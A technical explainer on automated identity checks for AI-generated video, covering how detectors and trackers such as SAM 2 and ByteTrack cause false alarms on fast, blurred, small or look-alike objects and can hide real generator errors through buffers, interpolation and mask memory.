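# Tracker Errors and Generator Errors in Automated Identity Checks on AI-Generated Video

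## How an identity check works and how it can be wrong

An automated identity check is a program that follows the objects and characters in an AI-generated video from frame to frame and reports when one of them vanishes, appears from nowhere, changes into something else or trades places with another. Video generators still make all of these mistakes. Researchers use the checks to compare generators, and some also use the results to train generators to make fewer mistakes. The checks rely on other AI models to find and follow the objects, and those models make mistakes too, so a reported error may be in the video or in the checking.

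For example, a five-second clip of 120 frames might show a red ball bouncing across a kitchen floor. The tracker, the model that follows the ball, gives its position in every frame through frame 39 and none after that. The ball was in the middle of the picture with nothing in front of it, so the check flags a vanished object. The check would raise the same flag for a generator error or a tracker error. Someone who looks at frame 40 may find bare floor, which means the generator left the ball out, or may find the ball still there but blurred into a pink streak by its speed, which means the tracker lost it.

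Trackers do fail like this. *Benchmarking SAM2-based Trackers on FMOX* (2025) tests several trackers on fast-moving objects whose true positions are known. The trackers are built on SAM 2, a model that outlines an object and carries the outline through a video. In a sequence of a falling rubber, the tracker EfficientTAM returned nothing for frames 39, 40 and 41, right after a frame with strong motion blur. A strict check given the same output for a generated clip would report that the object had vanished.

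### What the check looks for

An identity violation is any case in which an object or character vanishes, appears, changes into something else or changes places with another without a cause in the scene. If the violation is really there in the frames, it is a generator error. A tracker error is a mistake by the models that do the checking, such as losing an object that the frames show correctly. Violations come in five kinds:

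- Disappearance: an object in plain view is gone in the next frame.
- Sudden appearance: an object stands in the open where the frame before had nothing. A second copy of an object already in view belongs here too.
- Abrupt mutation: the object keeps its place but turns into something else, or loses its shape, within a frame or two.
- Slow drift: the object changes so gradually that no two neighbouring frames look wrong together, yet the first and the last do not match.
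- Swap: one object takes over another's identity, as when two footballers cross and come out wearing each other's numbers.

Objects often leave view for legitimate reasons, as when a ball rolls out of the frame or behind a table leg, or a person walks through a door. An identity check must not count these disappearances as errors.

### From frames to flags

A typical check has four stages, each relying on the output of the one before. *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation* (Zhang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) describes one check, DynSC-Eval, that closely follows the usual order.

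An identity check begins with a detector, which receives frames, often with a few words naming what to look for, and outputs a box around each match. Zhang and colleagues use Grounding DINO, a detector that takes such text prompts. *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses the same detector on generated videos of robots handling objects, but only on every third frame and the last one. If the detector misses an object throughout, the object has no track (the record of its positions under one identity label), and the check cannot flag anything that happens to it. If the detector first finds the object at frame 30, the track begins mid-clip, and the object seems to have appeared suddenly. Two boxes on one object look like a duplicate, so *RoboProbe* treats an outline that lies at least 90% inside another as the same object. Detection errors can outweigh later ones. *Zero-Shot Multi-Animal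 Tracking in the Wild* (2025) reports that missed detections are the main source of error in its own system for following animals.

The tracker then takes the boxes and the frames and outputs tracks. Some trackers link each box to the nearest plausible box in the previous frame. Mask trackers such as SAM 2 carry the object's outline forward, and point trackers such as CoTracker3 follow chosen points on its surface or edge. A tracker that loses the object produces a false disappearance. If the detector then detects the object again under a new label, a false sudden appearance follows a few frames later, so one tracking error can cause two flags.

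A tracker can also move to the wrong object. *SAM3Dual* (2026), a report on a tracker entered in a video segmentation contest, describes how the outline can settle on a neighbour that looks like the target, leaving the real target unmarked. An identity check can then wrongly report a swap or the neighbour's disappearance. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) reports error rates for SAM 2 on fairly orderly footage of robot tasks, with tracking started from correct boxes to rule out detection errors. On average, SAM 2 held the object throughout in 98.3% of cases, lost it for good in 1.0% and confused it with a nearby object in 0.6%. Fast or blurred footage is harder to track, so these rates will not apply to every clip.

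Next, an image model turns each crop of the object into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises how the object looks. The check compares two crops by their embedding distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists. Zhang and colleagues scale every embedding to length one, so the distance between frames *s* and *t* is simply

$$d(f_s, f_t) = 1 - f_s \cdot f_t$$

Two identical crops have distance 0, and the distance grows as their embeddings point in more different directions. Embeddings vary a little from frame to frame even when nothing is wrong, so Zhang and colleagues average them in pairs before comparing neighbours. A passing hand or a lot of background in the crop can still increase the distance and produce a false mutation, as can an object turning round. Yang and colleagues had this problem with cups in a related test of whether objects keep their shape.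 Once a cup shows a new side to the camera, comparing it with the old side is no longer meaningful, so they give those cases to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images.

The last stage applies rules to the tracks and distances to decide what to flag. DynSC-Eval flags a sudden appearance when a track starts after the beginning of the clip and away from the edges of the picture, and the previous frame had no matching object in that spot. It applies the same rule in reverse to disappearances. It flags a mutation when the distance between neighbouring averaged embeddings exceeds a threshold, which is 0.35 for general video and 0.16 for driving scenes, where Zhang and colleagues wanted a stricter test. It has no separate rule for swaps, so a swap would be caught only if it registered as a mutation.

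A rule of this sort misses slow drift. Suppose an object's embedding turns by 10 degrees at each step. Neighbouring frames are then only 1 − cos 10°, or about 0.015, apart, which is far below the threshold. After five steps in the same direction, the embedding is 1 − cos 50°, or about 0.36, from where it started. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compare later frames with the average of the track's first four, on tracks of at least 16 frames. For people, *MBench* (2026) compares every face embedding in a track with the mean of the whole track. Both methods assume that the track stayed on one object. If the tracker switched to a lookalike halfway through, the comparison will show drift that the video does not contain.

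The rules can also give a wrong result when every model has worked correctly. *PEDRA* (2025), a set of measures for generated pedestrians, counts a person as disappearing mid-scene if their last position is outside a 10% margin at each edge of the frame. Someone who steps behind a parked van in the middle of the picture meets that definition. Yang and colleagues count a track as vanished only if it has at least five sightings, lasts at least 12 frames, ends inside the picture at least six frames before the clip does, and has no other track continuing it. Their matching step also bridges gaps of up to six frames, so that a brief occlusion does not count as vanishing. Under those rules, the kitchen ball is not flagged if the tracker finds it again at frame 43, but neither is a ball that the generator actually left out for three frames.

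### When a lost track counts as a lost object

A simpler approach is to count how long each object stays in view. Rakheja, Ashdhir and colleagues (2025), in *World Consistency Score*, propose a measure of this kind as one of four parts of an overall score for generated video. Their object-permanence formula is

$$OP = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_{t=t_i^{start}}^{T} v_i(t)}{T - t_i^{start} + 1}$$

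Here *N* is the number of objects, *T* is the number of frames, and the start time is the frame in which object *i* first appears. In the definition, *v* is 1 when the object is visible in frame *t* "according to the tracker" and 0 when it is not. The formula thus gives the share of the clip, from each object's first appearance onward, in which the tracker marks that object as visible, averaged over objects.

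If the ball is the only object in a 120-frame video and the tracker records its position only in the first 39 frames, the score is 39/120, or 0.325. The score is the same whether the generator erased the ball at frame 40, the tracker lost it while it was still bouncing in full view, or it rolled out of the picture.

The score depends on how the tracker labels an object after losing it, as well as on how many frames it misses. Suppose the tracker misses the ball only in frames 40 to 42. If it then resumes the old track, the score is 117/120, or 0.975. If it records the ball as a new object instead, the clip's score is the average of two objects. The first scores 0.325 and the second, present in all 78 frames from its supposed first appearance, scores 1, so the average is about 0.66. The same three missed frames therefore lower the score by either 0.025 or 0.34, on identical video. Rakheja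 and colleagues describe unexplained appearances as suspect, but their formula doesn't penalize them. It starts counting only when an object appears, so one that appears from nowhere and stays to the end gets full marks.

Rakheja and colleagues suggest repairs. The check could excuse an object that was heading for the edge when last seen, or one that another object's outline covers completely, and it could compare embeddings to recognise a returning object under a new label. These would help with lawful disappearances and split tracks. But the first two rely on the same tracker, and none of them helps with a ball that the tracker loses in the open and never finds again. Rakheja and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on its detectors and trackers and may degrade on imagery those tools cannot handle. They had not yet built the score when they wrote, so the correlation of 0.80 with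 human judgement in their comparison of metrics is an estimate of what they hoped to reach. The formula is useful here for its logic, since any count of tracked frames has the same confusion.

### Four possible outcomes

For any one track, there either is a generator error or there is not, and the check either raises a flag or stays silent.

| | The track contains a generator error | The track contains no generator error |
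|---|---|---|
| The check raises a flag | Correct flag | False alarm |
| The check raises no flag | Miss | Correct silence |

When the check flags the ball as missing, the flag is correct if the ball is gone and a false alarm if the ball is still there as a streak. The check misses the error if the ball vanishes at frame 40 and the tracker switches to a nearby red apple without a break in the track. Trackers can hide defects in other ways too. In the ordinary case, the ball stays, the tracker follows it, and the check flags nothing.

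Sensitivity and specificity together measure how well a check performs. Sensitivity is the share of tracks with a generator error that the check flags, calculated as correct flags divided by the sum of correct flags and misses. Specificity is the share of tracks without a generator error that it does not flag, calculated as correctly unflagged tracks divided by the sum of correctly unflagged tracks and false alarms. Neither means much alone, since a check that flagged every track would have a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of zero.

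Both shares count tracks, which the check itself produces. If the detector never finds an object, that object has no track, so failing to flag its disappearance does not lower the sensitivity. A flag can also count as correct by luck. If the tracker loses the ball at frame 40 and the generator makes it vanish at frame 80, the flag counts as correct because the track contains a generator error, even though the flag points to frame 40 and was caused by the tracker's error.

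### Why the output alone cannot settle it

Filling in that table requires knowing what was in the frames. Researchers who study trackers usually know this because their footage comes with a record of the target's true position. *When Trackers Fail* (2026) can therefore sort 79,457 samples by whether the target was visible and whether SAM 3, the successor to SAM 2, handled it correctly. SAM 3 was correct on 22.2% of the samples with a visible target and on 60.1% of those where the target was absent. The collection overrepresents failures by design, so these percentages are not accuracy rates for ordinary video. But all four combinations occur, so a tracker can fail both when the target is visible and when it is absent.

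A clip generated from a text prompt comes with no such record. No camera filmed a real ball, so there is no other source for where it was at frame 41. Some tests avoid this problem by asking for a video that has a real counterpart. *PISA Experiments* (2025) has generators continue scenes of falling objects and measures how far the object's outline overlaps with its outline in the real recording. In *Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?*, He, Averbuch-Elor and Ma (2026) crop ordinary views out of 360° footage, so they still know where an object is after it leaves the view given to the model. Even so, they count an object as present only if SAM 2 finds it and a vision-language model recognises it, since a tracker may keep following a patch of the image after the object in it has decayed. He and colleagues note that most benchmarks in their area have no such reference.

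The remaining option is to have people look at the frames. Yang and colleagues had two annotators label each of 761 generated robot videos for five types of violation, including object persistence. Before discussing their differences, the two agreed on 85.7% to 94.6% of the videos, depending on the type. That is good enough to test an automated check against, but careful viewers still differ on a fair number of clips, and some of these may be truly in between. *PEDRA* lists three things that can end a track in the middle of the picture: a tracking failure, an occlusion, and visual degradation in which a pedestrian becomes undetectable or vanishes. A ball that the generator renders as a faint smudge for two frames could reasonably count as either a tracking failure or visual degradation. Zhang and colleagues call the start and end of a track "intrinsically ambiguous", and they exclude the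 four frames next to a mid-clip start or end from their appearance distances.

Changing the tracker can change a check's result even when the video stays the same. *Taking Apart and Putting Together* (2026) examines TubeletGraph, a system that detects when an object in a video changes state, such as being taken apart. TubeletGraph looks for a change when its tracker loses an object. In one video, SAM 2.1 lost the rubber case of a game controller just after a person pulled it off, so TubeletGraph detected the change. SAM 3 continued to track the case, so the cue came too late and TubeletGraph reported no change. Across the whole test set, replacing SAM 2.1 with SAM 3, the better tracker, lowered TubeletGraph's F1 score for transformations from 12.5 to 3.3. F1 combines the share of transformations the system finds with the share of its reports that are correct.

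## Why trackers lose fast, blurred and small objects

A tracker finds an object by comparing each new frame with what it has stored from earlier ones, usually the object's last position, its appearance or both. Fast motion makes the last position a poor guide, and blur changes the appearance. A small object has few pixels to compare, so the tracker can lose it after a modest change in position or appearance. These conditions often occur together. In a crowded scene, the tracker can also switch to a similar object nearby.

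### Fast motion

Many trackers link boxes from frame to frame by their overlap. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. Suppose a box of width *w* moves sideways by *d* pixels, with *d* smaller than *w*. The old and new boxes share a strip of width *w* − *d* and together cover a width of *w* + *d*. The height cancels out, so

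$$\text{overlap} = \frac{w-d}{w+d}$$

If the ball on the kitchen floor moves 15 pixels right between frames and its box is 200 pixels wide, the overlap is 185/215, or 0.86. If the box is only 20 pixels wide, the overlap is 5/35, or 0.14. If the small box also moves 15 pixels down, the overlap drops to 0.03.

A tracker accepts a link only above some minimum overlap. With a minimum of 0.3, the formula allows a box to move about 0.54 times its width per frame, which is 108 pixels for the 200-pixel box and just under 11 for the 20-pixel box. Speed therefore matters relative to size, but benchmarks often define it in pixels alone. *MOSEv2* (Ding, Ying and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 5,024 difficult real videos with an outline of each target, labels a target as fast if it moves more than 20 pixels per frame on average. At exactly 20 pixels per frame, the 200-pixel box still overlaps its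 old position by 0.82, while the 20-pixel box does not overlap its old position at all.

Skipping frames has the same effect as speeding up the object. If a check runs its detector on every third frame, as *RoboProbe* does, the same ball moves 45 pixels between detections. The large box then overlaps its previous position by 0.63, but the small box doesn't overlap at all, so a tracker could not link the small box by overlap alone.

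Velocity prediction reduces the problem. The tracker estimates how far the object moves per frame, shifts the old box by that amount, and compares the new box with the shifted one. A common method is the Kalman filter, which updates its estimates of position and velocity after each detection. If the ball keeps rolling 15 pixels to the right per frame, the shifted box matches the new one and the overlap is 1, whatever the ball's size.

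Prediction fails when an object suddenly changes direction or speed. Suppose the 20-pixel ball hits a table leg and bounces straight back, so that in the next frame it is 15 pixels to the left of its last position. The tracker predicted a position 15 pixels to the right, so the error is 30 pixels and the overlap is zero. Without prediction, the overlap would have been 0.14. If the ball stops instead, prediction lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.14. A sudden camera movement can cause such errors for every object in the frame at once. Prediction can also carry a track across a real glitch, so that the check misses it.

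Mask trackers work differently. *SAM 2++* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extends SAM 2 to follow boxes and points as well as outlines. Both models store features of past frames together with the outlines they predicted there, and compare the features of each new frame with that memory. They then predict an outline and, separately, whether the target is present. If they wrongly predict that it is absent, they report a false disappearance even when the object is in plain view.

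Many box trackers search only a crop around the target's last position, so they can't find an object that leaves the crop between two frames. *SAM 2++* avoids this by searching the full frame, but Zhang and colleagues still list fast motion among its weaknesses, along with severe occlusion and similar objects nearby. They suggest adding a model of motion.

### Blur

A camera collects light for part of the time between frames, and an object that moves during that time appears blurred. A video generator has no shutter, but it reproduces the blur because it is trained on filmed video.

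A ball approximated as a square of width *w* that moves *s* pixels during the exposure leaves a streak *w* + *s* pixels wide. Only the middle *w* − *s* pixels show the ball for the full exposure and look solid. Towards the ends, the ball's colour mixes with the floor's. The solid fraction of the streak is therefore (*w* − *s*)/(*w* + *s*), the same expression as for box overlap. If the exposure lasts for the whole interval between frames, a 200-pixel ball moving 15 pixels leaves a streak of 215 pixels, of which 185 are solid. A 20-pixel ball moving the same distance leaves a streak of 35 pixels, of which only 5 are solid. If the small ball moves 60 pixels, no part of the streak is solid. Each pixel shows the ball for at most a third of the exposure, so a red ball on a white floor becomes a pale pink streak.

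Blur weakens detection first. Detectors rely heavily on edges, where brightness or colour changes sharply. When a smear spreads an edge over 15 pixels, the change from one pixel to the next is a fifteenth of what it was. The detector's confidence drops, and if it falls below the check's threshold, the object gets no box in that frame.

The outline also becomes uncertain. For the 20-pixel ball, one outline could cover only the 5 solid pixels and another the full 35-pixel streak. Their overlap is only 0.14, although both describe the same ball in the same frame. A tracker that switches from one to the other between frames will record an abrupt change in size.

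Blur makes the embedding less accurate because it averages away any detail narrower than the smear, such as the number on a football shirt. A blurred crop can then be far enough from a sharp crop of the same player to cause a false mutation. It can also be closer than before to a blurred crop of a teammate. These errors may continue after the blur ends, because mask trackers store their own output. The memory in *SAM 2++* holds seven frames and new frames replace old ones, so a short run of blurred frames can replace most of the sharp ones. If the outline in those frames was wrong, the tracker will compare later frames with the wrong region.

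Blur also affects the reference outlines researchers use to score trackers. For the *SAM 2++* dataset, Zhang and colleagues counted motion blur in 4,332 of 6,000 videos, more than any other difficulty. They told annotators to infer a blurred target's approximate position from the previous frame and to avoid drastic changes between neighbouring outlines. This is sensible for real footage, where objects do not jump or vanish, but it makes the reference outline in a blurred frame partly a guess based on continuity. A tracker trained on such outlines learns to make the same guess.

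### Small objects

Image models divide a frame into cells and compute one list of features for each. SAM 2 compares a frame with its memory using cells of 16 by 16 pixels. A ball 200 pixels wide fits in a square with the area of about 156 cells, and it fills most of those cells completely. A ball 20 pixels wide extends over at least four cells. Those four cells contain 1,024 pixels, of which at most 400, or 39%, belong to the ball, so most of what the model stores about the ball describes the background.

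Trackers usually resize a frame before processing it, which makes small objects even harder to track. In *Tracking Any Point with Agentic Visual Reasoning*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran the point tracker AllTracker at its official setting of 384 by 512 pixels. At that size, a ball 20 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide frame shrinks to about 5 pixels.

Background pixels also affect the embedding that a check uses to detect mutations. If the detector draws the box 5 pixels too wide on every side, background makes up 9% of the crop for a square object 200 pixels wide, but 56% for one 20 pixels wide.

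In a simplified model, the embedding of a crop is a mixture of the object's embedding and the floor's, weighted by area. Suppose the object moves from dark tiles to white ones, and the embeddings of the object and the two kinds of tile are all unrelated. The embedding distance between the two crops is then about 0.01 for the large object and 0.61 for the small one. Neither object has changed, but the second distance is well above the threshold of 0.35 that DynSC-Eval uses for general video. Real image models do not mix features this simply, and many give more weight to whatever is in the centre. But the background still affects the small object's crop more, so a small object passing over a changing background can look like a mutation.

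### Look-alikes and crossings

Matching boxes by overlap can clearly favour the wrong object. Suppose two identical 20-pixel balls roll towards each other at 15 pixels per frame, one slightly closer to the camera. The left edge of ball A is at pixel 0 and that of ball B is at pixel 20. One frame later they have passed each other, with A at 15 and B at 5. A's old box has an overlap of 0.6 with B's new box but only 0.14 with A's new box, and the same is true in reverse for B, so the tracker swaps their labels.

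Velocity prediction gets this case right because it places A at 15 and B at 5. If the balls instead touch and stop, A is still at 0 and B is still at 20. A's predicted box then overlaps B's actual box by 0.6 and A's actual box by 0.14, so the prediction causes the swap.

Appearance could resolve both cases if the objects looked different. Identical balls look the same, so the embeddings don't reveal a swap. If the tracker swaps two footballers in the same kit, the mismatch may appear as a false mutation only when their faces or numbers are sharp again.

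Trackers that match by appearance can switch to a similar object even when the two objects never cross. In one driving video, Chen and colleagues used AllTracker to follow points on a parked car. When the car went out of sight and came back, AllTracker placed the points on a different car. People make similar errors. In one of the benchmark's source videos, the human label jumps from one apple to its neighbour. Crowded scenes contain many objects that could be confused in this way. Ding and colleagues counted an average of 13.6 similar-looking objects per target in the first frames of *MOSEv2*, compared with 3.7 in DAVIS 2017, an older test set in which most targets are prominent and isolated.

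### How well current trackers do on hard footage

Most tests of mask trackers use a score from 0 to 100 that averages how much the predicted mask overlaps the true one and how closely their boundaries match. Loose outlines and lost objects both lower the score, so a score of 50 does not mean that the tracker lost half of its targets. With no extra training, the large version of SAM 2 scores 90.7 on DAVIS 2017 but 50.7 on MOSEv2.

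The usual boundary measure overstates trackers' accuracy on small objects. It allows an error of up to 0.8% of the frame's diagonal, which is about 12 pixels in a 1,280 by 720 video, or more than half the width of the 20-pixel ball. In an example from Ding and colleagues, the predicted outline of a chopstick covering 955 pixels did not touch the true outline anywhere, yet its boundary score was 0.91 out of 1. Their revised measure ties the tolerance to the object's size and gives the same prediction a score of zero.

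They used the revised measure to break down the results by condition. The table gives the scores of a smaller version of SAM 2, again without extra training, as an identity check would normally use it. The last column covers only the parts of a video after a target has disappeared and returned.

| Condition in *MOSEv2* | Score | Score after a target's return |
|---|---|---|
| Small, inconspicuous or camouflaged target | 28.5 | 10.5 |
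| Several similar objects close together | 36.6 | 14.3 |
| Target partly or fully hidden at some point | 43.5 | 20.8 |
| Underwater, at night or in bad weather | 49.2 | 24.4 |
| Average of all nine conditions | 36.8 | 17.0 |

All seven trackers in this comparison scored below their own average on small, inconspicuous or camouflaged targets. The category mixes size with camouflage, so the drop cannot be attributed to size alone. Speed is not among the nine conditions, and the dataset has no label for blur, so these results do not show how much either lowers a tracker's score.

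The low scores after a target's return matter for identity checks because a tracker that misses a returning object can cause the check to flag a legitimate disappearance. Adding motion prediction helps. SAMURAI, a version of SAM 2 with a Kalman filter, scored 34.9 on the parts of the videos after targets returned, compared with 27.1 for SAM 2. Both were large versions trained on *MOSEv2*. However, SAMURAI also more often marked absent targets as present.

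SAM 3 still has this problem. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Complex Video Object Segmentation via Tracking-Enhanced Prompt* that SAM 3 scored 46.6 on the *MOSEv2* test set, and 31.5 after a target returned. The SAM 2 figures come from a different set of *MOSEv2* videos, so comparing the two models' scores does not show which is better.

The same paper describes the winning entry in a 2026 contest, which adds a vision-language model and a second tracker to SAM 3. The vision-language model looks for targets with a feature that words can describe, such as a logo, and the second tracker follows tiny targets. When a box from either one disagrees with SAM 3's outline, the system can use the box to correct the outline. The vision-language model alone raised the score to 55.6, and the second tracker added another 1.3 points. Look-alikes may therefore lower SAM 3's score on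 these videos more than small size does, but the second tracker's smaller gain could also mean that tiny targets are harder to recover.

Point trackers have similar trouble. Chen and colleagues tested them on 2,000 questions from 272 real clips, each asking where a point marked in one frame is in another, or whether it is hidden. The location score is the share of visible points that the tracker calls visible and places close enough to the true position, averaged over five tolerances from 1 to 16 pixels on a frame scaled to 256 by 256. AllTracker, with access to the full video, gave these results:

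| Type of scene | Location score | Correct on whether the point is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Robots handling objects | 74.2 | 82.8% |
| Driving and streets | 70.0 | 76.0% |
| Sports and performances | 66.5 | 81.9% |
| Everyday activities | 65.8 | 85.0% |
| Biomedical scenes | 60.0 | 82.0% |
| Animals and nature | 58.6 | 73.6% |
| All scenes | 66.8 | 81.5% |

A check for disappearances depends mainly on the second column. AllTracker's visible-or-hidden output was wrong for nearly one point in five. Its score of 81.5% was only 2.5 percentage points higher than a program would get by always answering "visible", because about 79% of the points in the test were visible. Such a program, however, would never detect a disappearance.

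When AllTracker ran at a higher resolution, with the long side at 1,024 pixels, its location score rose to 67.9, but its accuracy in predicting whether points were visible fell to 80.2%.

Many of the errors are false disappearances, in which a tracker marks a visible point as hidden. When a point had been hidden and was visible again, the five full-video trackers in the test marked it as hidden in 15% to 28% of cases. Chen and colleagues also built an agent in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, inspects enlarged parts of the frames before answering. The agent and the high-resolution AllTracker gave different answers about visibility on 270 questions. The agent was correct on 215 of them, and 192 of those 215 were false disappearances by AllTracker.

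Trackers do worse after longer absences, especially with things that move. In a separate test on video from head-worn cameras, two people labelled points on objects and surfaces that had returned to view. AllTracker's location score was 78.6 on static surfaces but only 23.2 on people and moved objects, whose visibility it judged correctly 48.6% of the time. An identity check can reduce the effect of such errors by following many points on each object and flagging a disappearance only when most of them are gone. This helps little if the points fail together. In one of these recordings, a target came back after 76 seconds and AllTracker marked all ten of its points as hidden.

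### Accuracy on generated footage

None of these evaluations tests a tracker on AI-generated video. The closest is a comparison by Chen and colleagues between real video and synthetic video, which simulation software rendered and supplied with exact positions. AllTracker scored 67.6 for location on real video and 78.1 on synthetic video. CoTracker3 scored 64.3 on real video and 72.8 on synthetic video.

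Trackers may not show the same gain on AI-generated clips. Point trackers often learn from rendered video, so the synthetic test may resemble their training data. Simulated objects also follow the simulator's rules and do not melt or split for no reason.

Which method scores higher can depend on the type of footage. Given only two frames and no tools, GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than AllTracker on real video (59.7 to 58.2) but far lower on synthetic video (48.1 to 68.2). A ranking from real footage may therefore not hold for generated footage either.

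Generated clips could be easier or harder to track than the benchmarks above. Many are short and show one large subject, which suits trackers. But they can also contain shimmering textures and limbs that change shape, which are probably rare in tracker training data. Benchmark figures are therefore at best a rough guide to how often a tracker will fail on generated clips.

### Why difficulty does not identify the cause

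Generators also make most of their mistakes on small, fast and crowded objects, and *PEDRA* found the strongest artifacts in pedestrians who cover few pixels. Trackers and generators probably fail on these objects for related reasons. Most video generators work on a compressed version of the video, in which one cell stands for a block of pixels, so a small object has few cells there too. Difficulty is therefore a confounder, a factor that raises both error rates and so makes it hard to tell whether the tracker or the generator caused a flag.

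Suppose a check examines 1,000 tracks of large, slow objects, of which 10 contain a generator error. It flags 80% of the tracks with an error and 1% of those without, which gives 8 correct flags and about 10 false alarms. The table compares this with 1,000 tracks of small, fast objects in three situations. "Worse" means 100 tracks with a generator error instead of 10, or false alarms on 10% of the tracks without one instead of 1%. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the check always flags 80% of the tracks with an error.

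| Tracks | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and slow | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| Small and fast, only the tracker is worse | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| Small and fast, only the generator is worse | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| Small and fast, both are worse | 80 | 90 | 47% |

In all three situations, small, fast objects raise far more flags than large, slow ones, but the share of those flags that are correct ranges from 7% to 90%. When both models are worse, that share is almost the same as for large, slow objects, so an object's size and speed are almost no help in judging whether its flag is correct.

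When both models are worse, ignoring every flag on a small, fast object would remove 90 of the 100 false alarms across the two groups, but also 80 of the 88 correct flags.

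## How trackers hide real defects

A tracker can also report an unbroken track through frames in which the object is missing or has turned into something else. The check then has nothing to flag and misses the generator error. Misses are harder to discover than false alarms because nothing prompts a reviewer to look at the frames. They can arise from the rules that join boxes into tracks, the memory of a mask tracker, the visibility output of a point tracker, or the embeddings that compare an object's appearance over time.

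### Prediction, buffers and gap filling

Many box trackers do not end a track as soon as they lose the object. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a widely used tracker that keeps a lost track for 30 frames while a Kalman filter continues to predict where the object should be. If a new box overlaps the predicted one by at least 0.2, the tracker can give it the old label.

Suppose the kitchen clip has 120 frames at 24 frames per second, and a ball 200 pixels wide rolls to the right at 15 pixels per frame. The generator leaves the ball out of frames 40 to 51, then draws it in frame 52 where it would have been if it had kept rolling. A viewer would see the ball disappear for 12 frames, or half a second, and then come back.

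ByteTrack finds no box for the ball in frame 40 and moves the track to the buffer. By frame 52, 13 frames after the last detection, the predicted box has moved 13 × 15 = 195 pixels to the right, which is exactly where the ball is. The overlap is close to 1 and the track has been lost for only 12 of the 30 permitted frames, so the ball gets its old label back.

ByteTrack does not output positions for lost tracks, so the record still has a 12-frame gap. An optional last step fills such gaps by interpolation. If the tracker detected box *B* at frames *a* and *b* but not in between, the box for a frame *t* between them is

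$$B_t = B_a + \frac{t-a}{b-a}\,(B_b - B_a)$$

Zhang and colleagues use this interpolation for gaps of up to 20 frames, and it improved their benchmark scores. In the kitchen clip, *a* is 39 and *b* is 52, so frame 45 gets a box 6/13 of the way between the two detections. That box is 90 pixels to the right of the last real detection and contains only floor.

The table shows what a check receives in each case. The score comes from the object-permanence formula of Rakheja and colleagues, who suggest ByteTrack as one tracker to use with it.

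| Tracker settings | Labels for the ball | Frames with a position | Score | What a check could flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No buffer | 2 | 108 | 0.66 | A disappearance and a sudden appearance |
| 30-frame buffer | 1 | 108 | 0.90 | A gap, if the check looks inside tracks |
| Buffer and interpolation | 1 | 120 | 1.00 | Nothing |

Once the tracker has a buffer, a check that counts label changes finds none, and a check for tracks that start or end mid-clip also finds nothing. Yang and colleagues' rules would probably find nothing either if applied to these tracks. Their rule for vanishing requires that no track continues the lost one. Their rule for sudden appearance applies only if the new object appears alongside the original for at least six frames, and here there is only ever one ball.

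The buffer hides a glitch only if the object comes back close enough to its predicted position. If the ball returns *d* pixels to the side of that position, the overlap (*w* − *d*)/(*w* + *d*) is at least 0.2 when *d* is no more than two-thirds of *w*. That allows an error of 133 pixels for the 200-pixel ball but only 13 for a 20-pixel one. Buffers therefore hide brief disappearances most easily on large, steady objects, such as a vase that disappears from a shelf and comes back exactly where the tracker predicts.

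Suppose instead that the generator resumes the ball's movement from where it stopped, as if no time had passed. In frame 52, the ball is 15 pixels from its last position instead of 195, so the prediction is off by 180 pixels and the overlap is only 0.05. The tracker gives the ball a new label, which the check can flag. A tracker that also matches by appearance might still restore the old label.

Buffer lengths are measured in frames, so their duration depends on how many frames per second the tracker receives. Thirty frames last 1.25 seconds at 24 frames per second. If the tracker receives only every third frame, thirty frames cover 3.75 seconds, which is most of a five-second clip.

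ByteTrack can also hide the fading of an object that never disappears completely. Many trackers discard boxes with low confidence scores. ByteTrack first matches the boxes that score above 0.6, then tries to match the remaining tracks to the weaker boxes. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, this second step keeps a person's track intact as someone else blocks the view and the person's score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then 0.1. It could do the same for a generated ball that dissolves into a smudge and forms again.

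The extra step compares only positions, because appearance is unreliable in blurred or partly hidden crops. If the ball turns into an apple in the same place and the detector gives the apple a low score, the tracker can give the apple the ball's label. Only the embedding comparison could then detect the change.

### Mask memory

SAM 2 has no explicit model of motion, so it uses appearance to reconnect a track after a gap. If a ball slowly turns into an apple, the tracker's memory gradually fills with frames of the apple, so the apple matches the memory and the track continues. SAM 2 can also keep following a shape after the object has decayed beyond recognition, as He and colleagues observed.

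Stricter rules for updating the memory can limit this. *A Distractor-Aware Memory for Visual Object Tracking with SAM2* (2024) warns that storing a badly wrong outline corrupts the memory and eventually makes tracking fail. Its tracker adds a second memory that updates only when, among other conditions, the target is present, at least five frames have passed since the last update, and the outline's area is within 20% of its median over the last ten frames. The area condition would exclude a ball that suddenly doubles in size but not one that turns into an apple of the same size.

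A tracker's memory can also hide a disappearance by moving a track to a look-alike. In *SAM 2*, Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues (2024) name identical juggling balls as a hard case. Their model follows each object separately, without exchanging information between tracks, so two tracks can end up on the same ball. If a generator drops one of three balls in mid-air, the missing ball's track may move to a neighbour. The check would then have three unbroken tracks for two balls. It could catch this by looking for tracks whose outlines nearly coincide.

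Such jumps occur on real footage. *Zero-Shot Multi-Animal Tracking in the Wild* reports that SAM 2 sometimes switches to a similar animal when the target is hidden or leaves the scene, and that several animals in a crowd sometimes end up in one track. When a generator deletes an animal, the tracker loses its target much as it does when a real animal walks away, so similar jumps are likely on generated video.

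The jump may be detectable from the tracker's internal results. SAM 2 produces three candidate outlines per frame and keeps the one it rates highest. According to *A Distractor-Aware Memory for Visual Object Tracking with SAM2*, the rejected outlines often include the look-alike in the frames before SAM 2 switches to it. A check that saved all three outlines could therefore mark the track as doubtful, although the published method uses them to improve tracking, not to detect generator errors.

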